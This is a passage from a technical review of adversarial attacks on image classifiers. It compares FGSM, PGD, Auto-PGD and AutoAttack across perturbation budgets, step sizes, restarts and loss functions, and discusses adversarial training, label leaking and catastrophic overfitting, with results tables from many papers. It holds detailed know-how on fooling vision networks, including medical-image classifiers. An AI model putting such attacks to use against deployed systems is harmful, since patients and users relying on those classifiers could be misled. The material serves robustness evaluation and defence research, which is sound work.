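| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 (Korotkova and Katrutsa) | 8/255 | 16/255 | 0.3 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet (Kurakin and colleagues) | 2/255 | 16/255 | 0.05 |

The exponents run from 0.05 to 2.4, and on MNIST alone they differ widely at similar budgets. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet budgets lie beyond the range that Cubuk and colleagues fitted, so these results do not refute the law on those datasets. However, one cannot extrapolate from the error at a tiny budget to the error at 8/255. An exponent well above 1 appears where few images lie close to a class boundary and many lie a little further away, as in the small MNIST network. An exponent near zero means that the curve has already flattened.

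### What shifts the curve

Each image has a threshold, the size of the smallest change that fools the network. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define robust accuracy at a budget ε as the share of images whose threshold is larger than ε. Accuracy therefore drops steeply at budgets where many images have their threshold. They estimate the thresholds directly, with attacks that search for the smallest successful change instead of the highest loss within a fixed budget. A single run then gives the full curve of accuracy against budget, which by construction never rises as the budget grows.

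When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget for a set of defended CIFAR-10 networks, 17 of them moved at least five places in the ranking, because the curves of different networks can cross.

A linear estimate shows what the threshold depends on. Let m be the margin, the logit of the correct class minus that of its closest rival. A change of size ε in the L∞ norm can lower m by up to ε‖∇m‖₁, so the threshold is about

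ε* ≈ m / ‖∇m‖₁

An image with a margin of 6 and a gradient norm of 3 per brightness level has a threshold of about two levels. Multiplying all logits by ten raises the margin and the gradient by the same factor, so the threshold doesn't change. A wide margin therefore protects an image only if the gradient doesn't grow in proportion. Cubuk and colleagues trained MNIST networks with an extra penalty that made them more confident and widened their margins. The networks resisted white-box attacks better, but not attacks computed on other models, so part of the improvement may come from gradients that are less useful to the attacker.

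**Pixel scaling** changes the units of the gradient and of ε. Many programs subtract the average pixel value and divide by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, a budget of 0.1 in the rescaled values is only 0.025 in the original ones, so a plot that mixes the two scales shifts one of the curves by a factor of four. Pixel values are also bounded. When they range from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 lets the attacker turn any picture into any other, so larger budgets add nothing. In Mandal's MNIST test, accuracy under FGSM was 5.3% at ε = 1.0 and 5.2% at 1.5.

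Part of a budget can also go unused because pixel values can't go beyond their limits. Korotkova and Katrutsa's FGSM changed practically all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, but an average of only 476 of the 784 in an MNIST image, probably because the black background of a digit can't get any darker.

Their study also illustrates why ε means little without its norm. They ran PGD with an L1 budget, which limits the sum of all changes, and FGSM with an L∞ budget, which limits each change separately. At 64/255, about a quarter of a pixel value's range, PGD lowered ResNet-56's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 94.4% to 94.2%, while FGSM lowered it to 20.9%. The L1 budget covered all 3,072 values in an image combined, whereas the L∞ budget allowed each value to change by the full amount.

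**Input dimension** affects the thresholds through the gradient norm, which has one term per pixel value. Having more values does not by itself make a network more fragile. Suppose a 32 × 32 picture is enlarged to 224 × 224 by copying each pixel into a 7 × 7 block, and the network averages each block. The gradient then has 49 times as many entries, each 1/49 as large, so ‖∇m‖₁ and the L∞ threshold stay the same. The L2 threshold becomes seven times larger, because the same change repeated over 49 pixels has seven times the L2 length. Real networks also respond to detail finer than the blocks, which gives the attacker new directions to use.

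Korotkova and Katrutsa's FGSM results on CIFAR-10 fit this account. ResNet-56 takes the images at their original size, while the Vision Transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, takes inputs with 150,528 values. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 (3,072 values) | 94.4 | 50.7 | 41.5 | 32.6 | 20.9 |
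| ViT (150,528 values) | 97.3 | 22.6 | 16.0 | 13.2 | 12.7 |

The transformer is more accurate on clean images but much less accurate under attack. Input size may be one reason, but the two networks also differ in design, size and training, so the comparison cannot separate these causes.

**The number of classes** matters because the attacker only needs to reach the closest rival class. If the other logits stay the same, adding a class can lower an image's threshold but never raise it. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include many close rivals, which helps explain why its curves drop within the first one or two brightness levels.

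With two classes, an attack can change every label and still leave accuracy well above zero. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, attacked networks that judge whether a scan shows a malignant tumour. At ε = 0.004, about one brightness level, PGD lowered accuracy from 75.4% to 25.6% on CT scans, from 76.4% to 23.9% on mammograms and from 92.4% to 7.65% on brain MRI. In all three cases, the accuracies before and after the attack add up to about 100%. This is what happens if the attack pushes every image away from the label that the network predicted, whether or not that label was right. Every correct answer becomes wrong and every wrong answer becomes correct. A larger budget then can't lower accuracy any further, even on CT scans and mammograms, where about a quarter of the answers are still correct.

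### Does the architecture matter?

Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, compared five networks on three kinds of medical image, at budgets from 0.01 to 10. They scaled the pixels to between 0 and 1, and a budget of 10 would exceed that range, so the budgets are presumably in brightness levels. The simplest network has five convolutional layers, and the others are ResNets with 8 to 50 layers. PGD took 20 steps, each a tenth of the budget. All five networks classified 95% to 97% of clean images correctly. The table shows the networks' accuracy under FGSM, then under PGD.

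| Images and budget | Five layers | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, ε = 1 | 88.8 / 88.4 | 24.6 / 15.1 | 15.1 / 7.1 | 5.8 / 0.4 | 9.4 / 0.8 |
| Skin lesions, ε = 0.1 | 92.8 / 92.6 | 66.3 / 53.3 | 49.4 / 38.2 | 53.2 / 41.8 | 49.1 / 43.6 |
| Retina scans, ε = 2 | 88.6 / 78.4 | 63.9 / 55.9 | 63.0 / 35.2 | 67.9 / 38.0 | 68.7 / 36.1 |

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that simpler networks are more robust and advise hospitals without a defence to pick the smallest one that performs well. The five-layer network stands out as the most robust on all three data sets. But the table shows results at the budgets where the most and least robust networks differed most, so the differences are smaller at other budgets. The three larger ResNets have no consistent order of robustness, and their results on skin and retina images often vary by ten points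 or more between training runs. The five-layer network also has larger filters and none of the shortcut connections of a ResNet, so its advantage may not come from its size.

The choice of data affects the curve at least as much. PGD reduces ResNet-50's accuracy to 44% on skin lesions with a budget of a tenth of a level, and to 36% on retina scans with a budget of two levels. Testing both at the same budget would make skin-lesion classification look hopeless or retina classification look safe.

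Network size has no simple effect on robustness for ordinary photographs either. Kurakin and colleagues varied the width of Inception v3 from half to twice the normal number of filters. Without adversarial training, networks of intermediate width kept a larger share of their accuracy under attack than narrower or wider ones.

### Recent networks, including transformers

Iterative attacks are also much stronger than one-step attacks on transformers. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) reports results for ten transformer models on a tinted version of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The models' accuracy was 24% to 33% under one-step FGSM and 0.6% to 9.4% under iterative PGD.

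*Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) covers two ResNets and two Vision Transformers. Here are the accuracies in per cent.

| | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 67.3 | 80.1 | 80.0 | 78.8 |
| FGSM | 15.5 | 52.5 | 46.8 | 48.2 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 9.7 | 5.1 | 6.3 |

FGSM had the advantage of larger perturbations. The paper gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of how little an image has changed, as about 14 decibels for FGSM and 38 for PGD. By the usual formula, FGSM changed pixel values by nearly 50 levels on average and PGD by about 3. PGD did far more damage with roughly a fifteenth of the change, a ratio close to the one in Pochimireddy and colleagues' settings. The transformers did about as well as ResNet-50, so there is no evidence here that the transformer design protects against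 these attacks.

Sweeps over several budgets agree with the older curves for iterative attacks. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), PGD's success rate rises with ε on Vision Transformers and on variants of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compares FGSM with seven-step PGD on two transformers during adversarial fine-tuning. The two attacks produce similar perturbations at small budgets, but as ε grows, the perturbations become less alike and FGSM becomes weaker relative to PGD.

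FGSM's decline at large budgets is less general. In Korotkova and Katrutsa's sweep, accuracy on both networks keeps falling up to 64/255, although the transformer's curve is nearly flat by then, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. A budget of 64/255 exceeds the 0.2 (51/255) at which Carlini and colleagues consider most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, so some of the final gain may come from destroying the image. But accuracy also falls from 8/255 to 32/255, a range where Kurakin and colleagues found FGSM's curve on ImageNet almost flat.

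## How do step size, number of steps and starting point affect the comparison?

With a fixed budget and loss, FGSM always gives the same result on the same network and images. PGD also needs a step size, a number of steps and a starting point. These settings differ between papers, and some papers, like Mandal's, don't report them. Some settings make PGD weaker than FGSM, and others make its measured strength level off at a budget where many more errors are still possible.

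### How far the steps can reach

A pixel value can move at most Tα from its starting value in T steps of size α. Whether it can reach the limit of the budget depends on how large α is relative to that budget.

With α = ε/T, the steps add up to exactly ε, so a value that starts at the clean input reaches the edge of the ball only if its gradient never changes sign. Each step in the wrong direction reduces the final distance by 2α, because the value moves back by α instead of forward by α. With ten steps, one wrong step leaves the value 0.8ε from where it started, and three leave it 0.4ε away.

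With α = 2.5ε/T, each of ten steps covers a quarter of ε. A value that moves three steps in the wrong direction can still reach the opposite edge in the remaining seven.

If the step size α and the number of steps T stay the same at every budget, part of a large budget goes unused. The table compares the three schedules for ten steps from the clean input. The first number in each cell is how far a value gets, in brightness levels, if all ten steps go in the same direction, and the second is how far it gets if the first step goes the wrong way.

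| Step size | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε/10 | 4 / 3.2 | 8 / 6.4 | 16 / 12.8 |
| 2.5ε/10 | 4 / 4 | 8 / 8 | 16 / 16 |
| 1 at every budget | 4 / 4 | 8 / 8 | 10 / 8 |

At ε = 16, the fixed schedule changes a pixel value by at most 10 levels, while FGSM changes it by 16. All budgets from 10 upwards give the same attack, so the success rate stays constant beyond that point for any model. Kurakin and colleagues avoided this by taking more steps at larger budgets.

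Longer steps reach further but search more coarsely. In the earlier two-coordinate example, where the loss changes by a + b − b²/8, the largest possible gain at ε = 12 is 14, at b = 4. With ten steps of 1.2, b ends up alternating between 3.6 and 4.8, and the final gain is 13.92. Steps of 3 produce the cycle described earlier and a final gain of 13.5. With steps of 24, or 2ε, b jumps from one edge of the ball to the other, and the best point the attack visits gains only 6, the same as FGSM.

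### The same budget with different steps

*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) tests attacks on metrics that measure how similar two images look. Given a reference image and two distorted copies, the attack alters the copy that the metric rates closer to the reference until the metric prefers the other one. Both FGSM and PGD could change each pixel by at most 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is about four brightness levels. PGD took up to 30 steps. FGSM tried increasing budgets up to the limit and stopped at the first success, so it did not miss attacks that worked at a smaller budget but failed at a larger one.

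The table gives the percentage of judgements that each attack reversed, counting only cases where the metric had agreed with people. SSIM compares local image statistics with a fixed formula, while LPIPS compares the internal outputs of an image network.

| Metric | FGSM | PGD, α = 0.001 | PGD, α = 0.00375 | PGD, α = 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reach of the steps | – | ε | 3.75ε | 6ε |
| Euclidean distance | 24.8 | 24.1 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
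| SSIM | 54.5 | 53.6 | 54.8 | 54.8 |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 49.7 | 77.9 | 87.8 | 88.4 |
| LPIPS with VGG | 67.7 | 88.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 |

For Euclidean distance, the best move for each pixel is always away from the reference, so the gradient signs never change and PGD can't beat FGSM. With the longer steps, each attack produces 2,419 reversals. With steps of 0.001, PGD produces 71 fewer. Thirty of these steps only just add up to the limit, and missing one would reduce the number of reversals by about that much.

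For LPIPS the signs do change, and PGD is well ahead of FGSM. But at the same budget and number of steps, its lead on the AlexNet version grows from 28 points with the shortest steps to 39 with the longest. Most of the improvement comes by 3.75ε. The longer steps also alter the images more, though within the same limit.

In their main comparison, Ghildyal and Liu limited the perturbation to 0.05 for FGSM and 0.03 for PGD. FGSM reversed 39% of the judgements based on Euclidean distance and PGD reversed 24%, but most of that gap comes from the unequal limits. When both limits were 0.03, FGSM reversed less than one percentage point more than PGD.

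*When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* uses ten steps of ε/10 from the clean input, which add up to exactly ε. The networks predict from two kinds of picture (a price chart and a grid of technical indicators) whether the gold price will rise the next day. Their scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for guessing and −1 if every prediction is wrong. These are the scores under PGD for days on which the price moved by at least 0.8%.

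| Network and picture | Clean | 0.25/255 | 1/255 | 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, price chart | 0.091 | 0.042 | −0.101 | −0.279 |
| Small network, indicators | 0.100 | 0.035 | −0.187 | −0.410 |
| ResNet-18, price chart | 0.109 | −0.489 | −0.977 | −0.999 |
| ResNet-18, indicators | 0.108 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −1.000 |

The attack makes ResNet-18 misclassify every indicator picture with a change of a quarter of a brightness level, so no other schedule could cause more errors. The small network's accuracy is still falling at 2/255, so a schedule whose steps can move the image further might cause more errors there.

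A third case is harder to explain. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) follows up an earlier result in which PGD did worse than FGSM on two cybersecurity datasets. It tested five step sizes from 0.005 to 0.10, each with ten steps, and 0.01 gave the weakest attack. The paper attributes this to steps overshooting at small budgets such as 0.033, after which clipping keeps the attack from reaching the edge of the ball. But clipping an overshoot puts the value exactly on the edge. The steps are too short at large budgets, where ten steps of 0.01 cover only a third of a budget of 0.30. That can't fully explain the result either, because steps of 0.005 cover half as much and did better. The paper recommends setting the step size α to ε/T at each budget, which lets the attack use the whole budget only if every step goes in the same direction.

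### How many steps are enough?

According to Carlini and colleagues, the number of steps an attack needs grows roughly in proportion to the budget and shrinks in proportion to the step size. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a budget of 8/255, they expect white-box attacks with steps of 1/255 to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps. They advise doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate doesn't rise. The step size must stay fixed in this test. If the step size α is set to ε/T, doubling the number of steps T halves α, and the attack can still move no further than the budget ε in total.

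Recent measurements suggest that most of the gain in attack strength comes in the early steps. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, the average loss during a 20-step attack at ε = 0.1 rises and then levels off, fastest on the network without adversarial training. However, a levelled-off loss at one budget is a poor guide to accuracy at another. Two networks, one trained on attacks at ε = 0.1 and the other at ε = 0.2, had similar loss curves in this test, and the areas under the curves differed by about 14%, but at a test budget of 0.2 their robust accuracies differed by nearly 60 percentage points.

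Few images need many steps, but an attacker doesn't know in advance which ones do. Doldo and colleagues point out that the standard PGD in three common software libraries runs every step even after it has found a misclassification. Their version stops when the attack succeeds or enters a cycle. On several ImageNet networks, it often needed only a tenth of the usual steps. In those cases, a limit of 1,000 steps takes about as much computation as a limit of 100 does with standard PGD.

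### Random starts and restarts

A random start can help the attack avoid a poor local maximum near the clean image, or a region where the gradient is useless. It can also increase the distance a pixel value must move to reach the edge of the ball, to as much as 2ε. If the loss is linear and the steps add up to only ε, half of the pixel values don't reach the edge. On average, a value ends at 0.75ε in the right direction, so the attack gets three quarters of FGSM's gain. Ten steps of 0.25ε are enough from any starting point, because eight of them already cover 2ε.

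*When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* found that random starts with several restarts did not strengthen the attack at 2/255, and takes this as a sign that the loss is nearly linear. If it is, the gradient signs hardly change, and taking short steps from the clean input does not weaken the attack. But if the random-start runs also used steps of ε/10, they would have been at a disadvantage, and the result would be weak evidence that the loss is nearly linear.

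An attack with restarts succeeds on an image if at least one of its runs does. If each run succeeds with probability p, R independent runs give the attack a success probability of 1 − (1 − p)ᴿ. Ten runs raise the chance from 10% to 65% when p = 0.1, but only from 1% to about 10% when p = 0.01, and they don't help when p is zero. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten starting points have worked well in earlier research. They also cite a finding that random starts can reduce the perturbation an attack needs by 10%.

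### When the loss gives no direction

More steps and restarts are useless if the gradient is zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇J = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ

where z are the logits, p the probabilities, y the correct class, and the sum runs over the other classes. If the network is almost certain of the correct class, then p_y is nearly 1, every other pᵢ is nearly 0, and the whole gradient almost vanishes. In exact arithmetic this wouldn't matter to an L∞ attack, which uses only the signs. But computers round very small numbers to zero, and the sign of zero is zero, so the pixel doesn't move.

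With two classes whose logits differ by a margin of m, the wrong class has a probability of about e⁻ᵐ. At a margin of 10 this is 0.00005, which is small but harmless. At a margin of about 88 it is close to the smallest positive value that ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent at full precision. A network can reach a margin that large without becoming more robust, because multiplying all logits by 100 turns a margin of 1 into 100.

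*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested PGD with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, at ε = 0.031. With the cross-entropy loss, all three attacks left 78.9% of images correctly classified. With the CW loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, they left 40% to 42%. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the cross-entropy also made PGD effective.

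The CW loss still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein therefore propose the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the gap by another gap:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 8 and 4, the DLR is −2/6, or about −0.33, and it remains so if all logits are a hundred times larger. (The formula needs at least three classes, so it can't serve for two-class problems such as the gold-price task.)

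The loss can affect an attack's strength more than the step sizes do. Across 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks, the PGD variant that most often did best left an average of 54.8% of images correctly classified when it used cross-entropy and 50.4% when it used the CW loss. With cross-entropy, Croce and Hein's automatic step sizes, described next, lowered the average only to 54.0%.

### How Auto-PGD sets its steps

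Auto-PGD starts with long steps to explore the ball, then takes shorter ones to increase the loss further around the best point it has found. The first steps have size 2ε, enough to cross the ball. The user chooses only the number of steps. Each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move, which keeps the attack from changing direction too abruptly.

The attack can halve its step size at set checkpoints, which fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a 100-step run. It does so if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. To break cycles, it also does so if the step size was not reduced at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since then. After halving, it continues from the best point so far. At ε = 8, the step size starts at 16 levels and would be down to 1 after step 70 if the attack halved it at every checkpoint.

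Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with ordinary PGD, giving both 100 steps, five restarts and the cross-entropy loss. Even at ε/10 per step, 100 steps add up to 10ε, so the total distance an attack can move does not limit it. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for four defended CIFAR-10 networks, at budgets between 0.02 and 8/255. The last column shows the result for AutoAttack, which combines several attacks.

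| Network by | PGD, ε/10 | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | Auto-PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.9 | 44.8 | 46.5 | 44.6 | 44.0 |
| Pang and colleagues | 7.3 | 6.0 | 17.2 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Zhang and Wang | 67.4 | 66.8 | 57.3 | 62.0 | 36.6 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 40.2 |

The step size hardly matters on the first network. Steps of 2ε are much too large on the second but work best on the third. Croce and Hein suspect that the gradients are misleading on networks like the third, and that huge steps work there because they make the search partly random. No fixed step size suits all of these networks. Auto-PGD beat the best of six PGD versions on 32 of the 43 networks, but it can't help when the loss provides no useful gradient.

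AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of Auto-PGD. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a targeted form of the DLR loss and runs once towards each of nine wrong classes. The other two attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network, and Square Attack, which searches at random without gradients. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 defended networks, and the difference exceeded ten points for 13 of them. The exception was a network by Qin and colleagues, whose own evaluation used 200 steps and 180 restarts, or 36,000 gradients per image, and found a robust accuracy 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack did.

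AutoAttack can also miss errors. It left 18.5% of images correctly classified on one network whose output jumps as the input changes. Square Attack alone, with more queries and restarts, reduced this to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

### Checks on a budget sweep

Carlini and colleagues list several signs that an attack is not working properly, three of which apply directly to a curve of success against budget.

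The success rate should not fall as the budget grows, but FGSM can fail this check even when the code is correct, because it overshoots. Overshooting also rules out using binary search with FGSM to find each image's smallest successful budget, which Carlini and colleagues suggest to save computation. Binary search assumes that an attack that works at one budget works at all larger ones. In the two-coordinate example, with a required rise of 7, FGSM succeeds only at budgets between about 5.2 and 10.8. A binary search from 0 to 32 would try 16 first, fail, and then look only at larger budgets, so it would miss this range.

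The success rate should also reach 100% when the budget is unlimited. An attack that takes ten steps of one level can change each pixel by at most ten levels, so it fails this check unless changes of that size always fool the network. An attack whose gradients have vanished also fails, because the image stays the same however large the budget is. A sweep that stops at 8/255 or 16/255 may not reveal either fault.

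A one-step attack should not succeed more often than an iterative one. In Ghildyal and Liu's results, it does so by a narrow margin on Euclidean distance and SSIM when the iterative attack uses their shortest steps, but this does not happen with their longer steps. When a one-step attack does better, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at each step and trying smaller steps if the loss doesn't improve steadily. However, if the steps together cover less distance than the attack needs, they have to be larger or more numerous. Even when PGD fools more images overall, it may miss some that FGSM fools, so Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the strongest result for each image across all attacks.

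An attack that passes all three checks may still be too weak for a particular model. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a more direct test. It turns the model into a two-class classifier built so that every test input has an adversarial example within the budget, so an attack that fails to find one is too weak.

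## What changes when the model was trained to resist attacks?

A well-run PGD attack can make an undefended image network misclassify nearly every picture with pixel changes of only a few brightness levels. Adversarial training makes such errors rarer by training the network on attacked images. The difference in strength between FGSM and PGD then depends largely on which attack produced those images. Training on PGD images narrows the gap, while training on FGSM images can leave a network with almost perfect resistance to FGSM but none to PGD.

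### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues write the goal of adversarial training as

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the worst change to each image within the budget. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing weights that keep the loss low even then. Training alternates between the two. For each batch of images, it attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. By Danskin's theorem, this adjustment also lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, but Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on PGD images fall steadily during training.

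Adversarial training with FGSM requires two gradient computations per weight update, one for the image and one for the weights, while training with seven-step PGD requires eight. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared over twenty training methods under equal conditions and found that training a CIFAR-10 network took 33 minutes with FGSM and 116 minutes with PGD.

If the attack that takes less compute misses the worst point in the ball, the loss on its images is lower than the true worst case. Training can then reduce that loss either by making the network correct throughout the ball or by changing the shape of the loss surface so that the attack misses the errors.

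### After PGD training

The table shows percentage accuracy on clean and attacked images. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST. PGD took 20 steps on CIFAR-10, and 100 steps with 20 restarts on MNIST. The ResNet-18 results come from *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training* (Huang, Menkovski and colleagues, 2020).

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
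|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 90.9 | 23.7 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, PGD training | 74.6 | 50.6 | 44.4 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, PGD training | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST, PGD training | 98.8 | 95.6 | 89.3 |

PGD training reduces the gap between the attacks on ResNet-18 from 23.7 points to 6.2. It does so by flattening the loss around the data, so that the gradient at the clean image remains a better guide across the ball. Huang and colleagues measure the remaining curvature as

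‖∇J(x + εp) − ∇J(x)‖₂

where p is the sign of the gradient at x. This is how much the gradient changes over the length of an FGSM step. Among six networks that they trained on PGD images, the smallest gap between the attacks, 2.4 points, belongs to the network with the lowest curvature, and the largest, 6.4 points, to the one with the highest.

Attacks that use more computation still cause a few more errors. The MNIST network's accuracy under 100-step PGD fell from 91.8% to 89.3% when the attack used 20 restarts instead of one. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 48.4% of images correctly after ten attack steps and 46.3% after fifty.

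This protection weakens beyond the training budget, because training never lowers the loss outside the ball. Mądry and colleagues found that their networks did at least as well at smaller budgets as at the training budget, but accuracy on MNIST dropped sharply soon after the training budget of 0.3. The gap between the attacks also widens with the budget. For the PGD-trained network in *SORA*, it grows from 0.4 points at 3/255 to 14.5 points at 17/255.

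Training at a larger budget extends the protection but lowers accuracy on clean images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD. Clean accuracy was 94.0% without adversarial training, 81.9% after training at 8/255 and 60.3% after training at 16/255. Small networks may fail to learn from adversarial training at all. Some of those that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD images predicted the same class for every input.

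### Label leaking

A network trained on one-step attacks can classify attacked images more accurately than clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on batches in which half the images were attacked. They drew a new budget between 0 and 16 levels for each attacked image, because networks trained at one fixed budget resisted only attacks at that budget. The table shows accuracy in per cent for a network trained on FGSM images and for others trained on images attacked with a single step towards the least likely class.

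| Training and test attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, tested with FGSM | 76.6 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 87.0 |
| One step towards least likely class, tested with the same attack | 77.6 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| One step towards least likely class, tested with BIM towards that class | 77.4 | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

At ε = 8, FGSM raises the first network's accuracy by 12 points. Kurakin and colleagues call the cause label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label by a simple rule, so the perturbation contains information about the label that the network learns to use. The effect disappears if the attack does not use the true label, or if it takes many steps, which make the perturbation harder to predict. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise against testing with FGSM in its usual form and suggest replacing the true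 label with the one the network predicts.

Avoiding label leaking does not make the network robust. The networks trained on steps towards the least likely class show no leaking, but the iterative attack at ε = 8 leaves only 3.0% of images correctly classified, hardly better than the 1.8% for an undefended network.

Label leaking is an extreme form of the overshooting described earlier. Suppose the loss along FGSM's direction is 0.5 at the clean image, 1.8 halfway to the limit and 0.1 at the limit. The network gives the correct class probabilities of 61%, 17% and 90% at these points, respectively. FGSM training uses only the last point, where the loss is already low, so it does not correct the error halfway. PGD with short enough steps can stop at the halfway point.

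### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, describe a more sudden failure, which they call catastrophic overfitting. FGSM training first makes the network moderately robust. Then, within an epoch or two (one or two passes through the training data), accuracy under PGD drops to zero. In a run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion with a perturbation budget of 8/255, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

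Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse more closely by saving the weights every 25 batches. The collapse took 75 batches, or about a fifth of an epoch. In a coarser series of measurements, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Someone who watched only clean and FGSM accuracy would think training was going well. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD gave a brief warning, falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. (It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The first images to lose robustness tended to be those with the smallest margins.

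Whether training collapses depends strongly on the training budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks on CIFAR-10 at budgets from 1/255 to 16/255, in steps of 1/255, and tested each at its training budget using 50-step PGD with ten restarts. Plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255. Starting FGSM from a random point extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

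| Training attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FGSM from a random start | 45.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Two-step PGD | 48.4 | 9.9 | 47.3 | 14.3 |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.0 | 33.2 | 52.1 | 38.3 |

Two-step PGD can also fail, but only at larger budgets. This is consistent with curvature playing a role, because the error of the linear estimate grows with the square of the step length, and each of the two steps covers half the budget.

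The budget at which one-step training collapses varies, however. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255. At 6/255 it gave a robust accuracy of 20.6%, while the version with a random start collapsed to 0.1%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat these computationally intensive runs, so the reversal may be due to chance. One-step training can also produce real robustness. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues trained with random-start FGSM at a budget of 0.3 and reached 88.8% accuracy under PGD, compared with 89.9% for PGD training. For small networks, they could also compute the exact robust accuracy at 0.1, which was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

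### What causes the collapse?

Wong and colleagues suspected that networks collapse because their training examples lack variety. FGSM from the clean image changes each pixel value by the full budget or not at all, so the network never trains on smaller changes. As evidence, they found that PGD perturbations against collapsed networks tend to lie further inside the ball than those against robust ones. A random start would add variety to the training examples.

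Andriushchenko and Flammarion dispute this. As mentioned earlier, they obtained equally robust networks when they moved every PGD perturbation to a corner of the ball, which removes the intermediate values. In their view, a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter. For a step of size α from a uniformly random start, followed by clipping, the mean squared change to a pixel value is

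ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

With α = 1.25ε, the typical change is the square root of this, about 0.89ε, or 7.1 levels at a budget of 8. With α = 2ε it is exactly ε, the same size as FGSM's. This matches what Wong and colleagues had found at 8/255, where steps of 10/255 gave a robust accuracy of 46.1% and steps of 16/255 gave zero. Andriushchenko and Flammarion then trained with plain FGSM steps of 7/255, without a random start. Robust accuracy was 45.4%, compared with 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% with full-length FGSM. They stopped training before any collapse in all three cases. Randomness is therefore not essential, at least at this budget.

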